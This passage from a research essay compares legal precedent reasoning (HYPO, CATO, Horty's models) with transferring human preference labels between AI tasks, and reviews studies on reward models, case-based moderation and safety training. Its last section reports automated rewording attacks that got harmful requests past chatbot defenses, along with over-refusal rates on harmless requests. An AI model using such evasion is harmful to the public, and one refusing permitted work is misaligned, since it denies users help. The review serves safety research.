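The calculation for the robot also required some old labels about fragile objects. If the old task had involved only sturdy objects, a developer would not have the 20 percent figure and could not work it out from the 90 percent figure. Causal inference researchers call this requirement overlap, or positivity.

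Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested it with a collection of chatbot conversations. In one part, people had asked for help and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, they had tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was less harmful. The researchers used a version with synthetic labels added, so that every conversation had both kinds of judgment. They trained reward models to predict both and varied how often each kind of judgment was paired with its usual type of conversation.

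When the type of conversation and the type of judgment always went together in training, all three designs of reward model failed on unfamiliar combinations, such as a judgment of harmlessness on an ordinary request for help. Their accuracy was just below 55 percent, close to guessing. It rose as the training data included more mixed cases. A design that discouraged the model from encoding the type of conversation helped considerably, but only when the training data included some mixed cases.

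Overlap can be poor even within one kind of task. In a second experiment, the researchers scored chatbot answers for truthfulness and instruction-following, then generated labels from a fixed formula that weighted instruction-following three times as heavily as truthfulness. They tested the reward models on answers where the two qualities tended to diverge. Accuracy was 64.5 percent when the qualities had been unrelated in training and 57.8 percent when they had been strongly correlated (0.9), even though the same formula produced the labels in both cases. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so correlation between these qualities is ordinary.

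Reward models can also fail because of differences that no court would consider relevant. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on camera images of a simulated arm pushing a puck. The better attempts always had a blue background and the worse ones a gray background. For a second task, with a wall, the colors were reversed. After the researchers swapped the colors, a model trained on labels for the first task alone ranked only 23.3 percent of the pairs correctly. The looser version of their method, which uses stated reasons, ranked 79.3 percent correctly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in chatbots whose reward models favor length, bullet points or a confident tone. These features raise the predicted score without making people like the answer any better.

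A drop in accuracy on a new task is poor evidence that people's standards differ there. The difference in background color should not have blocked the transfer, since the reason for each preference was the same with either color.

### Differences that should stop a label

The legal and causal tests together suggest six differences that can properly block a label. The examples are invented unless a source is named.

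The simplest difference that should block the transfer is the absence of the reason for the label. People preferred a robot that carried cups slowly because the cups were full of coffee. In the new task the cups are empty, so the old labels no longer support slowness. They don't show that people now want speed either, so the developer needs some other basis for choosing. But one empty cup among many full ones is more like the harmless pockets in *Robinson*. Keeping the general rule may be easier and safer than having the robot check every cup.

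Whether the reason for a rule is absent in a new case also depends on what the reason was. Lamond describes a rule that a woman has not consented to sex if the man deceived her by impersonating her husband. The case for extending this rule to the impersonation of a boyfriend is strong if the reason is that intimacy with that particular person matters to her, but not if the reason is that the deception makes her commit adultery.

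In other cases the old reason still applies, but something new outweighs it. For example, people preferred a robot that opened the window all the way to let in fresh air, but today it is raining, and the rain could damage the wood floor. Fresh air is still good, so the developer has to check whether the new task adds reasons against the behavior, not only whether the old reason holds.

A feature that counts in favor of an answer on one task can count against it on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people value more in a summary than in a piece of creative writing. Suppose an answer's score is −(z − γ)², where z is its conciseness on a scale from 0 to 10 and γ is the ideal for the task, 8 for a summary and 3 for a story. An answer with a conciseness of 7 beats one with a conciseness of 4 as a summary, by −1 to −16, but loses by the same scores as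 a story. This difference between the tasks blocks the transfer of the label because it changes how much conciseness is worth. If the change of task had only added 5 points to every answer's score, the ranking would have stayed the same and the developer could have ignored it.

Mistakes may do more harm in the new task, or harm that nobody can undo. An assistant that clears out old files can ask before each deletion, which costs the user a minute, or delete without asking, which removes a needed file once in a hundred times. If restoring the file takes 10 minutes, not asking costs a tenth of a minute on average, and people sensibly prefer it. If there is no backup and recreating the file takes 1,000 minutes, the average cost is 10 minutes, and asking is better. The error rate is the same in both tasks, and so is the reason for disliking interruptions. A single label shows which side won but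 not by how much, so it can't tell a developer how much extra harm would reverse it. (In *Riley*, too, the intrusion on privacy was partly a matter of scale.)

Labels also come from particular people, and the new task may affect others. A homeowner prefers a cleaning robot that starts at once to one that waits until morning. In an apartment building, the neighbors would hear it too, and her preference doesn't settle what they should put up with. A milder version of this problem arises when the labelers differ from the eventual users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who like detailed, jargon-filled answers from a chatbot on specialized topics. Their labels are good evidence of what experts want but may mislead a developer about what patients want.

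The whole judgment need not stop at such a difference. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) assumes that each person's choices reflect both a goal of her own and safety limits that everyone shares. It tries to carry over only the shared part, to a new task whose own reward ignores safety. The system then seeks the highest total of

$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

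where s is the situation and a the action. This is a sensible division if the crowd's shared limits cover everyone at risk. If every labeler lives in a detached house, though, consideration for the neighbors downstairs may not be among the limits they share.

Finally, the labelers may not have been able to see what matters. People compare front-view videos of a robot closing a drawer and can't see that the arm scrapes the side of the cabinet. The old cabinet was steel, so the scraping did no damage, but the new one is painted wood. A developer should not assume that the labelers approved of scraping.

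The legal test would be too strict for labels here. A court may not distinguish a precedent by pointing to a fact that was already present in it, as good faith was in the trust case. That makes sense if the first court knew the fact and weighed it properly, but a labeler who never saw the scraping gave it no weight. If the new cabinet were also steel, and the developer discovered that scraping wears out the arm, she would have good reason to distrust the old labels for both tasks.

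Strictly speaking, extra harm and effects on other people are new considerations that outweigh an old reason. But they deserve separate questions because a developer can describe the arm's movements in both tasks accurately and still overlook them.

### What unlabeled attempts can reveal

Matching methods such as PEARL get recordings of the new task but no judgments on it. A robot arm could make exactly the same movements at a window in two offices, where people in one like quick attempts and people in the other like slow ones because their glass is thin. If the recordings don't include the thickness of the glass, the method receives identical data from both offices and produces the same labels, which will be wrong in at least one of them. Better matching can't correct those labels because the data lacks the fact needed to tell the offices apart.

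*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) shows a related limit. It uses the same Gromov-Wasserstein distance as PEARL to train a program to imitate an expert in a different setting. Its main theorem guarantees the best behavior only up to isometries, which are changes that leave every distance the same, such as a mirror reflection. A robot that should turn left could therefore learn to turn right. Repeating the training from different random starting points can produce the correct behavior, but choosing the correct run requires some measure of success in the new setting.

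Wang and colleagues built a partial warning system into PrefO2O. Their method represents each comparison by the difference between its two attempts, and matches comparisons in the new task with comparisons in the old ones. It then gives each carried label a weight:

$$w_j = \max_{\Upsilon}\, \bar p_{j,\Upsilon} \;\times\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_j}{\bar D}\right)$$

The first part measures agreement. If 80 percent of the matching weight for a new comparison comes from old comparisons in which the first attempt won, this part is 0.8. The second part measures familiarity. A neural network trained on the old comparisons compresses the new one and then reconstructs it. D_j is the reconstruction error, and D̄ is the average error on the old comparisons. With an average error, the second part is about 0.37 and the weight is 0.29. With three times the average error, the weight falls to 0.04, so the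 label has about a seventh as much influence.

In the experiments, removing this weighting made little difference on simple tasks such as closing a drawer. It mattered more for stacking cubes and for walking, where the old tasks contained few comparisons like the decisive ones in the new task. So the weights do detect some cases where the old judgments fit the new task poorly. But they measure whether the behavior is unfamiliar and whether the old labels agree, so a familiar movement gets a high weight even when its significance has changed.

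| Difference | What a matching method might notice | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reason is absent | The cups weigh less, if the recordings include weight | Whether weight was the reason for going slowly |
| A new consideration outweighs the reason | Unfamiliar movements or sensor readings | How much the new consideration matters |
| The feature counts the other way | Conflicting labels, if the old tasks already disagree about the feature | A reversal that first appears in the new task |
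| Harm is larger or irreversible | Usually nothing, because the damage comes after the recording | The cost of a mistake |
| Other people are affected | People who appear in the recording | What those people want |
| The labeler could not see what matters | Forces or contacts that the arm recorded and the video did not show | Whether the labeler would have cared |

Even the middle column is optimistic, since a method can detect a difference and still transfer the judgments. Wang and colleagues' method always chooses the best-supported label and then reduces its weight. They assume that the tasks belong to a related family, and they call it an open challenge to transfer to tasks whose preferences depend on entirely new aspects of behavior. Hong and colleagues' model has a similar limitation. It identified the right style in 96.4 percent of simulated demonstrations of new tasks, but it chooses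 from a fixed list of styles. They leave for future work a version that can decline to label behavior that isn't on the list.

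## Can the force of past judgments be computed?

Judges weigh the differences between two cases by reading and arguing, and a developer can compare two tasks the same way. Researchers in AI and law have spent nearly forty years writing programs that do parts of this work. Such a program can take descriptions of an old case and a new one and list the differences that count against following the old decision. If it also has the reason for that decision, it can sometimes determine that the decision settles the new case.

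### HYPO and CATO

Most of these programs descend from HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987. It dealt with disputes under U.S. trade secrets law, in which a company typically accuses a competitor or former employee of taking confidential information.

Courts often treat cases as alike even when their facts look very different. In *HYPO's Legacy*, Bench-Capon mentions a line of decisions in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking dangerous. HYPO therefore compares cases by dimensions, which are aspects of the facts that bear on the legal issue. One dimension is the number of outsiders the company told about its secret. Telling more outsiders weakens its claim. Some dimensions can help only one side. For example, the company's claim is stronger if the competitor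 bribed an employee, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the competitor.

HYPO had 13 dimensions and only 33 past cases, too few for statistics. It constructs arguments instead, in three steps. In *USM v. Marson Fastener*, a trade secret dispute over the manufacture of rivets, it first constructs an argument for the plaintiff, USM, using *Space Aero v. Darling*, an earlier case that the plaintiff won and that shares three dimensions with this one. It then produces a response for the defendant that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and that defendants won two other cases that are just as close to this one. Finally, it produces a reply for the plaintiff, for instance by distinguishing those two cases.

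One of the defendant's cases shares only two dimensions with *USM*, but HYPO treats it as equally close. HYPO ranks one precedent above another only if the first shares with the new case every dimension that the second does, plus at least one more. It therefore avoids the simple counting of shared properties that Goodman objected to, although Rissland and Ashley had already chosen which properties could count.

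In the 1990s Ashley and Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. They replaced the dimensions with 26 factors and analyzed 148 cases. A factor is a type of fact that is either present or absent and always favors the same side of a dispute. "The defendant knew the information was confidential" favors the plaintiff, and "the plaintiff took no security measures" favors the defendant.

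Many differences between two cases are no use for distinguishing them. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turn CATO's ideas into exact definitions. Let P⁺ be the factors in the precedent that favored the side that won it, and P⁻ those that favored the loser. Let N⁺ and N⁻ be the factors in the new case that favor the same two sides. The distinctions are

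$$D = (P^+ \setminus N^+)\;\cup\;(N^- \setminus P^-)$$

A distinction is either a factor that helped the winner of the past case and is missing from the new one, or a factor that would have helped the loser and is present only in the new one. Either kind makes the new case weaker for the side that won before.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Company B lost a suit against a former employee because it had taken no security measures. Company A, which also took no security measures, now sues its own former employee. Company A had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but this employee knew that the information was confidential. Both facts are differences from the precedent, but only the employee's knowledge is a distinction, because it helps Company A. The waiver makes the defendant's position even stronger than it was in the precedent.

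How much a distinction matters depends on what else supports the same point. CATO groups its factors under broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential, and groups those concerns under legal issues. A lawyer can emphasize a distinction if nothing in the other case supports the same concern, and her opponent can downplay it if another factor in that case does. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasize it and nobody can downplay it.

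The distinction is significant because the employee's knowledge supports the concern about notice, and nothing in Company B's case did. If Company B had sent its employee a written warning about secrecy, the defendant could have downplayed the difference, since both employees would have had notice. A factor can support several concerns, or one issue by several routes. A lawyer may then be able to emphasize the distinction under one concern or route while her opponent downplays it under another, in which case it doesn't count as significant.

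CATO's links also vary in strength. A factor weakly linked to a concern does not support that concern if the other side has a factor strongly linked to it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the precedent should not apply to Company A. That seems right if it means the precedent doesn't settle the case. Company A may still lose, because it took no security measures and then waived the agreement.

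### When a decision leaves no choice

HYPO and CATO help lawyers argue, but they don't determine when a precedent leaves a court no choice. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has formalized two accounts of when it does. They differ in whether the earlier court's reason for its decision matters.

An invented example shows the difference. An AI assistant proposes to delete a file, and a supervisor approves. Her stated reason is that the user asked for the deletion and a backup exists. The assistant's method bypasses the trash folder, so the assistant can't undo the deletion on its own, and this counts against approval. The file is also small, which makes deletion slightly less worrying, but the supervisor doesn't rely on that.

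Under Horty's result model, a precedent forces its result only in cases that are at least as strong for the winning side:

$$P^+ \subseteq N^+ \quad\text{and}\quad N^- \subseteq P^-$$

Every factor that favored the old result must be present again, with no new factor against that result. In CATO's terms, there must be no distinctions between the two cases.

The reason model uses the stated reason, R, which consists of some or all of the factors in P⁺. It treats the decision as a ruling that R outweighs all the opposing factors that were present. The precedent then forces its result whenever

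$$R \subseteq N^+ \quad\text{and}\quad N^- \subseteq P^-$$

Suppose a new case has the same facts, except that the file is large. Size works like the bribe in HYPO. A small file favors deletion, but a large one isn't in itself a reason against it. The result model leaves the new case open because one of the factors that favored deletion in the earlier case is missing. The reason model requires approval because the supervisor has already ruled that the request and the backup alone outweigh the lack of an undo.

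If the file is also in a shared folder, that is a new factor against deletion. Neither model then requires approval, because the supervisor never weighed her reason against other people's possible need for the file.

| New case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts | Approve | Approve |
| Same facts, but the assistant can undo the deletion | Approve | Approve |
| Large file | Open | Approve |
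| Large file in a shared folder | Open | Open |
| Small file in a shared folder | Open | Open |
| Small file, no backup | Open | Open |

The example has five factors, each present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. The supervisor's decision governs two of these combinations under the result model and four under the reason model. Each favorable factor that her reason leaves out doubles the number of cases the decision governs. If she had seen ten incidental facts in favor of deletion instead of one, the decision would have governed 1,024 times as many cases under the reason model as under the result model.

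A label without a reason therefore constrains later cases less than a label with one. A program can't determine which favorable facts the judgment depended on, so the cautious course is to require all of them in a later case. This is close to Goodhart's advice for decisions without opinions. ReCouPLe, the robot training method that attaches reasons to labels, similarly discounts whatever the stated reason does not explain.

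A short reason can also apply too broadly. If the supervisor had said only "because the user asked", the reason model would settle eight of the 32 cases, and it would force the assistant to delete an unrecoverable file that had no backup. She may not have meant that, but the model takes R as given and gives a careless reason the same force as a careful one.

Both models reproduce the main legal limits on distinguishing. In the trust case, the first recipient's good faith was an opposing factor, so it is already in P⁻, and the second recipient can't distinguish his case by pointing to his own good faith. His reliance on the property is a new factor, so the precedent no longer settles the outcome.

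Horty's models also avoid Alexander's objection to Lamond's account, because they never compare the strength of reasons. They only check whether one set of factors contains another. But this means any new opposing factor, however trivial, reopens the question. A folder shared with one colleague who never opens it has the same effect as one that a whole department uses every day.

### Reasons that cross from one task to another

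The reason model also treats factors as separate even when they serve the same purpose. Suppose the next file has no backup, but a version-control system keeps every earlier copy of it. The supervisor cited a backup as a reason, so the reason model leaves the case open. CATO's approach would group both factors under a concern such as "someone can recover the file". The missing backup would still be a distinction, but a lawyer could downplay it.

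This grouping matters even more when the task changes, although nobody built these systems to carry judgments between AI tasks. If the assistant's new task is to cancel a recurring meeting, "a backup exists" doesn't clearly apply. A developer can restate the supervisor's reason as "someone can restore what was lost", which applies to both files and meetings, and then run the same test on both tasks.

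She has also extended the decision by restating it. Restoring a backup returns exactly the same file, but a restored invitation may arrive after half the guests have made other plans. The supervisor might reject the broader reason if asked. Lord Atkin's versions of the rule in the snail case also varied in breadth, and we can't choose among them by comparing sets. We can use the models to work out what follows from a reason at a given level of generality, which at least makes the choice of level visible.

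### Building machine norms from decisions

Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit propose to give machines norms that people build up from such decisions. People would settle particular cases as they arise, rather than write a complete code of conduct in advance, and the reason model would determine what those decisions require in other cases. Canavotto suggested a robot that looks after children as a possible application. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes her summary of the plan, which she presented at a 2023 seminar in Germany.

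She described the resulting norms as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to circumstances. In the file example, suppose a different supervisor gets the case of the large file in the shared folder, and refuses permission because the folder is shared. The collection now contains two rulings, and neither supervisor had to foresee the other's case. A request and a backup together outweigh the lack of an undo, and a shared folder outweighs a request and a backup. If a user later asks the assistant to delete a shared file that has no backup, the refusal governs, even if the assistant could undo the deletion. If the shared file has a backup and is small, the question is open again, because the small size is a new reason to allow deletion.

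The method can also detect some contradictions between supervisors. Suppose one supervisor refuses a user's request to delete a large file in a private folder because the deletion can't be undone, even though a backup exists. Under the reason model, this conflicts with the first approval, in which a request and a backup outweighed the same concern. A program could flag the conflict before the refusal joins the collection. Under the result model there would be no conflict, because the first file was small. Ordinary training on labels would fit both decisions as closely as it could, and might produce a model that treats size as the reason for the difference.

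A related project, AXAIS ("Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems"), began in December 2024 (Ruhr University Bochum, *AXAIS has been funded!*, 2024). The logician Agata Ciabattoni leads it with Horty and Cristinel Mateis. According to its funder, the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), the team wants to solve two problems: writing norms into a formal language by hand can be impractical, and machine learning leaves people unsure what a system has learned and makes its decisions hard to justify. The team plans to combine language models with logic and legal reasoning. One aim is to translate large bodies of rules, such as traffic codes, into a form that a machine can use and explain.

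### Someone has to choose the factors

One objection is that most of the judgment goes into describing the case, before the program runs. Bench-Capon points out that in CATO only the human analyst sees the facts. The program receives a list of factors that somebody has already drawn up.

The result for the supervisor's file depends on that list. The reason model forced approval for the large file because "large" was not a factor against deletion. An analyst who thinks large files usually contain more work could reasonably make it one, and the precedent would then leave the case open. Somebody must also decide where "small" ends. HYPO could represent size as a scale and let the two sides argue about where it stopped favoring deletion, but with CATO's factors the analyst decides this before the argument starts.

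A fixed list of factors answers one old complaint about precedent. In a factor model, the missing tooth that Stevens's cruel parent used as an excuse is irrelevant because it isn't on the list. But the parent could try to add it, and the dispute would then be about what belongs on the list.

The assumption that a factor always favors the same side is also a limitation when judgments from one task are applied to another. Conciseness helps a summary but can hurt a story, so an analyst would need a separate factor for each task, or a factor such as "suitable length" that requires the analyst to make the judgment the program was meant to compute.

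Another approach is to learn how much each reason weighs. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, represent a case as a set of reasons for and against each option. In their example, your mother gave you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it, but your hungry niece is looking at it. The promise and your own pleasure each add 2 points to eating it. Her hunger adds 3 points to giving it away and her pleasure adds 2, but she stole a toy that day, which subtracts 3. Eating the cake wins by 4 points to 2.

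Other facts can change the weight of a reason. The niece regrets the theft, which reduces its weight from 3 to 1. Your mother releases you from the promise, which reduces its weight to zero. The reasons for giving the cake away now outweigh the reasons against it by 4 to 2. CATO doesn't have adjustable weights, but they would be useful for AI tasks because a user may withdraw an instruction halfway through.

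Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights from cases with known answers. Their program starts with a group of possible sets of weights, keeps those that get the most cases right, and combines and randomly alters them over 100 rounds. After training on 200 cases, it chose correctly in about 90 percent of new cases when the domain had 50 relevant considerations, and in well over 80 percent when it had 100. The cases were artificial, and the researchers calculated the answers from weights hidden from the program, whereas human judgments may not follow any single set of weights.

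A weighted model also gives an answer in cases that Horty's models leave open, even though past judgments may give that answer little support. Suppose the weights are 1 for the request, 1 for the backup, 2 for the small file and 3 against deletion for the lack of an undo. These weights fit the supervisor's approval, by 4 to 3, but count against deleting the large file, by 3 to 2. Weights of 2, 2, 1 and 3 also fit the approval but favor deleting the large file, by 4 to 3. The approval without its reason favors neither set, yet the learning program has to settle on one. If the supervisor's reason means that the request and the backup were enough by themselves, it would rule out refusing to delete the large file.

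Learning the weights also doesn't remove the need to choose the factors. Alcaraz and colleagues take the list of factors as given and suggest getting it by methods others have proposed. In GenEth, an earlier system by Michael and Susan Anderson, experts in the field name the ethically relevant features. This is sensible for a narrow job, such as reminding patients to take medicine. For a general assistant, someone would have to anticipate the relevant features of almost everything people do, and learning from cases was supposed to avoid much of that work.

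### Can language models find the distinctions?

A language model might do some of this work, either by identifying the factors or by comparing the cases. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models compare cases. They generated pairs of trade secrets cases, already described in CATO's terms, with four factors on each side of the comparison. They gave the models the rules and the hierarchy of concerns, and used a conventional program to calculate the correct answers.

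Six models did three tasks, each with 253 test items. The first task was to list all the distinctions between two cases, the second was to determine whether a lawyer could emphasize or downplay a given distinction, and the third was to list every significant distinction. On the third task, one missing or extra distinction made the answer wrong. All the models got every item right on the first task. The percentages of correct answers on the other two were as follows.

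| Model | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 22 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65 | 11 |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 30 | 0 |

Some of the drop in the last column comes from the strict scoring. A model that judged each distinction correctly 65 percent of the time would get four in a row right only 18 percent of the time, which is not far from Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. GPT-5's score is harder to explain this way. At 92 percent per distinction, it should have got four right 72 percent of the time and eight, the most these cases allow, 52 percent of the time, but it scored 23 percent. The comparison is rough because the researchers generated separate cases for each task, but it suggests that GPT-5 had trouble with organizing the whole analysis as well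 as with the individual steps.

In one item, gpt-oss-120b called a distinction significant because it found nothing else in the precedent on the same issue. It had missed another factor that supported the issue through a different concern.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-5 used 45 percent more tokens on its wrong answers about single distinctions than on its right ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer on its wrong answers in both tasks. The models therefore didn't reason longer when wrong as consistently as Zhang and colleagues claim. Harder items could also lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the pattern isn't good evidence that thinking longer makes a model worse.

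All six models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The larger limitation is that the test measures how well a language model imitates an existing program. A developer who has a list of factors and a hierarchy can run that program and get the right answer every time. She needs a language model mainly for the earlier step of reading an ordinary account of a case and deciding which factors are present. The researchers did that step for the models here.

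*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, October 2026) comes closer to that step. Zhang and Ashley tested whether three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, hold information about CATO's 26 factors in their internal activity as they read. A language model wrote thousands of short passages in which a given factor was present, such as a story about a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Two other models checked the labels, and a human audit confirmed 217 of 220.

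The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these detected all 26 factors almost perfectly in all three models. A separate tool divides that activity into thousands of components called features. Even a single feature scored between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the factor. This score is the chance that a passage with the factor ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

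But Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that a classifier that looked only at words and pairs of words did nearly as well. Passages about missing security measures may share a vocabulary, and the internal signals could reflect that wording rather than any grasp of the legal category. They also didn't ask the models to compare cases or decide which differences mattered.

One detail in the results gives some reason for doubt. CATO has separate factors for information that someone *could* obtain by taking a product apart and information that the defendant actually *did* obtain that way. In the smallest model, the best single feature for each factor has the same identification number, so both are apparently the same feature. That feature could still score about 0.95 on each factor, because passages about the other factor made up at most a small part of the comparison set. A supervisor's approval might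 depend on a similar difference, between a file that someone could restore and one that someone has restored. A harder test would use pairs of passages that share nearly all their words and differ only in the factor.

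## Does giving a language model past cases improve its decisions?

A developer can also show a language model some earlier human decisions, described in ordinary prose, and ask it to decide a new case. Nobody has to list in advance which facts matter, but it is hard to tell which facts the model relied on.

### Case Law Grounding

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) presents a procedure of this kind for decisions that depend on a group's own standards, such as whether to remove a comment from an online forum. Moderators usually work from written guidelines, which different people interpret differently. The procedure replaces the guidelines with past decisions and has three steps.

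In the first step, retrieval, a program turns each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the 15 past comments whose lists are closest to the new one's. In the second, selection, someone marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applying because of a critical difference. Chen and Zhang compare this to adopting or distinguishing a case. The last step, judgment, follows a fixed rule that takes the most common decision among the selected precedents and breaks a tie in favor of the closest one. If nobody selected any precedents, the procedure uses the decision from the closest of the 15.

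In the human-led version, members of the group selected the relevant past comments on a web page. In the model-led version, GPT-4 Turbo selected them, looking at one past comment and its outcome at a time. If it marks seven of the 15 as relevant, and moderators removed four of those and kept three, the procedure removes the new comment. A court wouldn't count precedents this way, and Chen and Zhang acknowledge that lawyers would respond to conflicting precedents with further argument.

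They tested the procedure on five groups. For three Reddit communities, the correct answer was what the moderators had done with the comment. The other two groups had rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the group's average rating, rounded. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was with past cases than with written guidelines.

| Group | Gain when people selected | Gain when the model selected |
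|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, but the samples were small. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. The guidelines were also at a disadvantage in the toxicity task because both groups of raters got the same list. Fifteen of a group's own ratings can show where that group draws the line between a 3 and a 4, which a general list can't do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the group uses the scale.

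It is also unclear how much the selection step contributed. Chen and Zhang instructed GPT-4 Turbo to treat a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one, but by Goodman's argument, any two comments do. The natural check is to skip selection and take a simple vote over the decisions in all 15 cases. Chen and Zhang plot the accuracy of that vote but don't report a statistical test comparing their method with it.

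Chen and Zhang also tested whether the precedents had to be binding. After selecting precedents, each person gave her own verdict, which could go against them. In four of the groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the guidelines. People apparently picked useful precedents but became less accurate when they departed from them. In the remaining group, r/AmItheAsshole, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than guideline-based ones. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's tolerance for doubtful comments explains the difference, but they didn't have the data to check.

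All these precedents were cases that moderators or raters happened to have judged. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen, Zhang and others proposed building a collection deliberately. According to Caputo's *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), their approach has experts modify a set of seed cases. Two versions of a case that differ in one fact can show whether that fact matters, but a sample of old decisions may never contain such a pair. Caputo instead proposes having a language model write examples of a principle such as fairness, then asking people which examples match what they mean by it. He notes that nobody has tested this yet.

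### What a model takes from a past case

A past case has facts and an outcome, and a model could respond to either. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, varied the two separately. They gave a model a written refund or claims policy, a customer's request and three past cases, and told it to decide by applying the policy. They chose close calls, which were requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had both approved and denied at least once when it decided each one four times without past cases.

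One customer wants a refund for a game she bought nine days ago and has played for three hours, because an update removed a cooperative mode that the store had advertised. The policy guarantees a refund only for less than two hours of play and leaves other requests to the company's discretion. The three past cases are near-copies of this one. In one, the company's anti-cheating system has banned the customer. In another, she bought the game 200 days ago and played it for 120 hours. DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six tries when the record showed that the company had denied the past requests, and every time when it showed that the company had approved them.

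The experiment used 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The increase was 30.9 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, which was tested only on policies of invented organizations.

Some of this is good legal reasoning. If the company refunded someone who had played for 120 hours, a customer with the same complaint and three hours of play has a stronger claim. Horty's result model would support the same conclusion. But a denial of the 120-hour request is no reason to deny the three-hour one. The averages combine both kinds of inference, so they don't show how often the models followed a precedent that they should have distinguished.

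The effect of the facts is harder to defend. Yao and colleagues also showed the past cases with no recorded decision, so that there was no precedent to follow. DeepSeek approved the new request 26.2 points less often next to three strong requests than next to three weak ones. Perhaps the new request looked worse by comparison. This could have been useful if it had helped the model notice real weaknesses, but then the drop should have been larger for requests that deserved denial. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The drop was 24.6 points where they would have approved and 23.3 where they would have denied. (The estimates are rough, and the true difference could be about 25 points in either direction.)

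In a separate run, the researchers gave DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The recorded decisions moved approvals by only 9 points, compared with 43 for near-copies of the request being decided. A lawyer would also give a remote case less weight, but the facts of these remote cases still moved approvals by 22 points. On these figures, a system that retrieves loosely related cases would lose most of the influence of the old decisions but keep most of the distortion from the cases' facts.

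### Cases alongside written safety rules

Past cases can also supplement written rules in training. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, wanted chatbots to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. They started from OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through detailed safety rules before it answers. They wrote detailed rules for twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to election falsehoods, and compared them with a few general rules illustrated by cases.

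They first added each set of instructions to the prompt without training the models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. For the disguised requests, a second language model kept rewording the request to get past the first model's defenses.

| Model and requests | No added instructions | Detailed rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
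| Llama 3 8B, disguised | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, plain | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, disguised | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Deepthought-8B, plain | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Deepthought-8B, disguised | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |

With disguised requests, both Llama models were much less safe when given the detailed rules than when given no instructions, and the version with cases was only slightly better. Deepthought-8B, which reasons before it answers, became safer with either version. The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules draw a model's attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company.

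They then developed a training method, CADA (case-augmented deliberative alignment). The model receives a harmful request along with the short rules and cases, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Complying earns a reward of −1, refusing without reasoning earns 0, and refusing with reasoning earns 1. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

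After training on 500 requests, Llama 3 8B complied with 20.4 percent of the disguised harmful requests, down from 44.4 percent. It refused 10.9 percent of the harmless requests, down from 12.0 percent, and Deepthought-8B refused 8.8 percent, down from 11.2 percent. The test had 250 harmless requests, so the two models made about three and six fewer refusals, respectively.

It isn't clear that the cases caused the improvement. When the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning instead of rewards, Llama 3 8B complied with 38.0 percent of the disguised requests after learning from reasoning based on detailed rules, and 30.5 percent after learning from reasoning based on short rules and cases. The model did better with the cases, but the rules were also shorter, and the researchers report no test of short rules alone. Using rewards with the short rules and cases lowered compliance further, to 20.4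 percent, but the researchers don't report using rewards with the detailed rules, so this drop shows the value of the rewards rather than of the cases.

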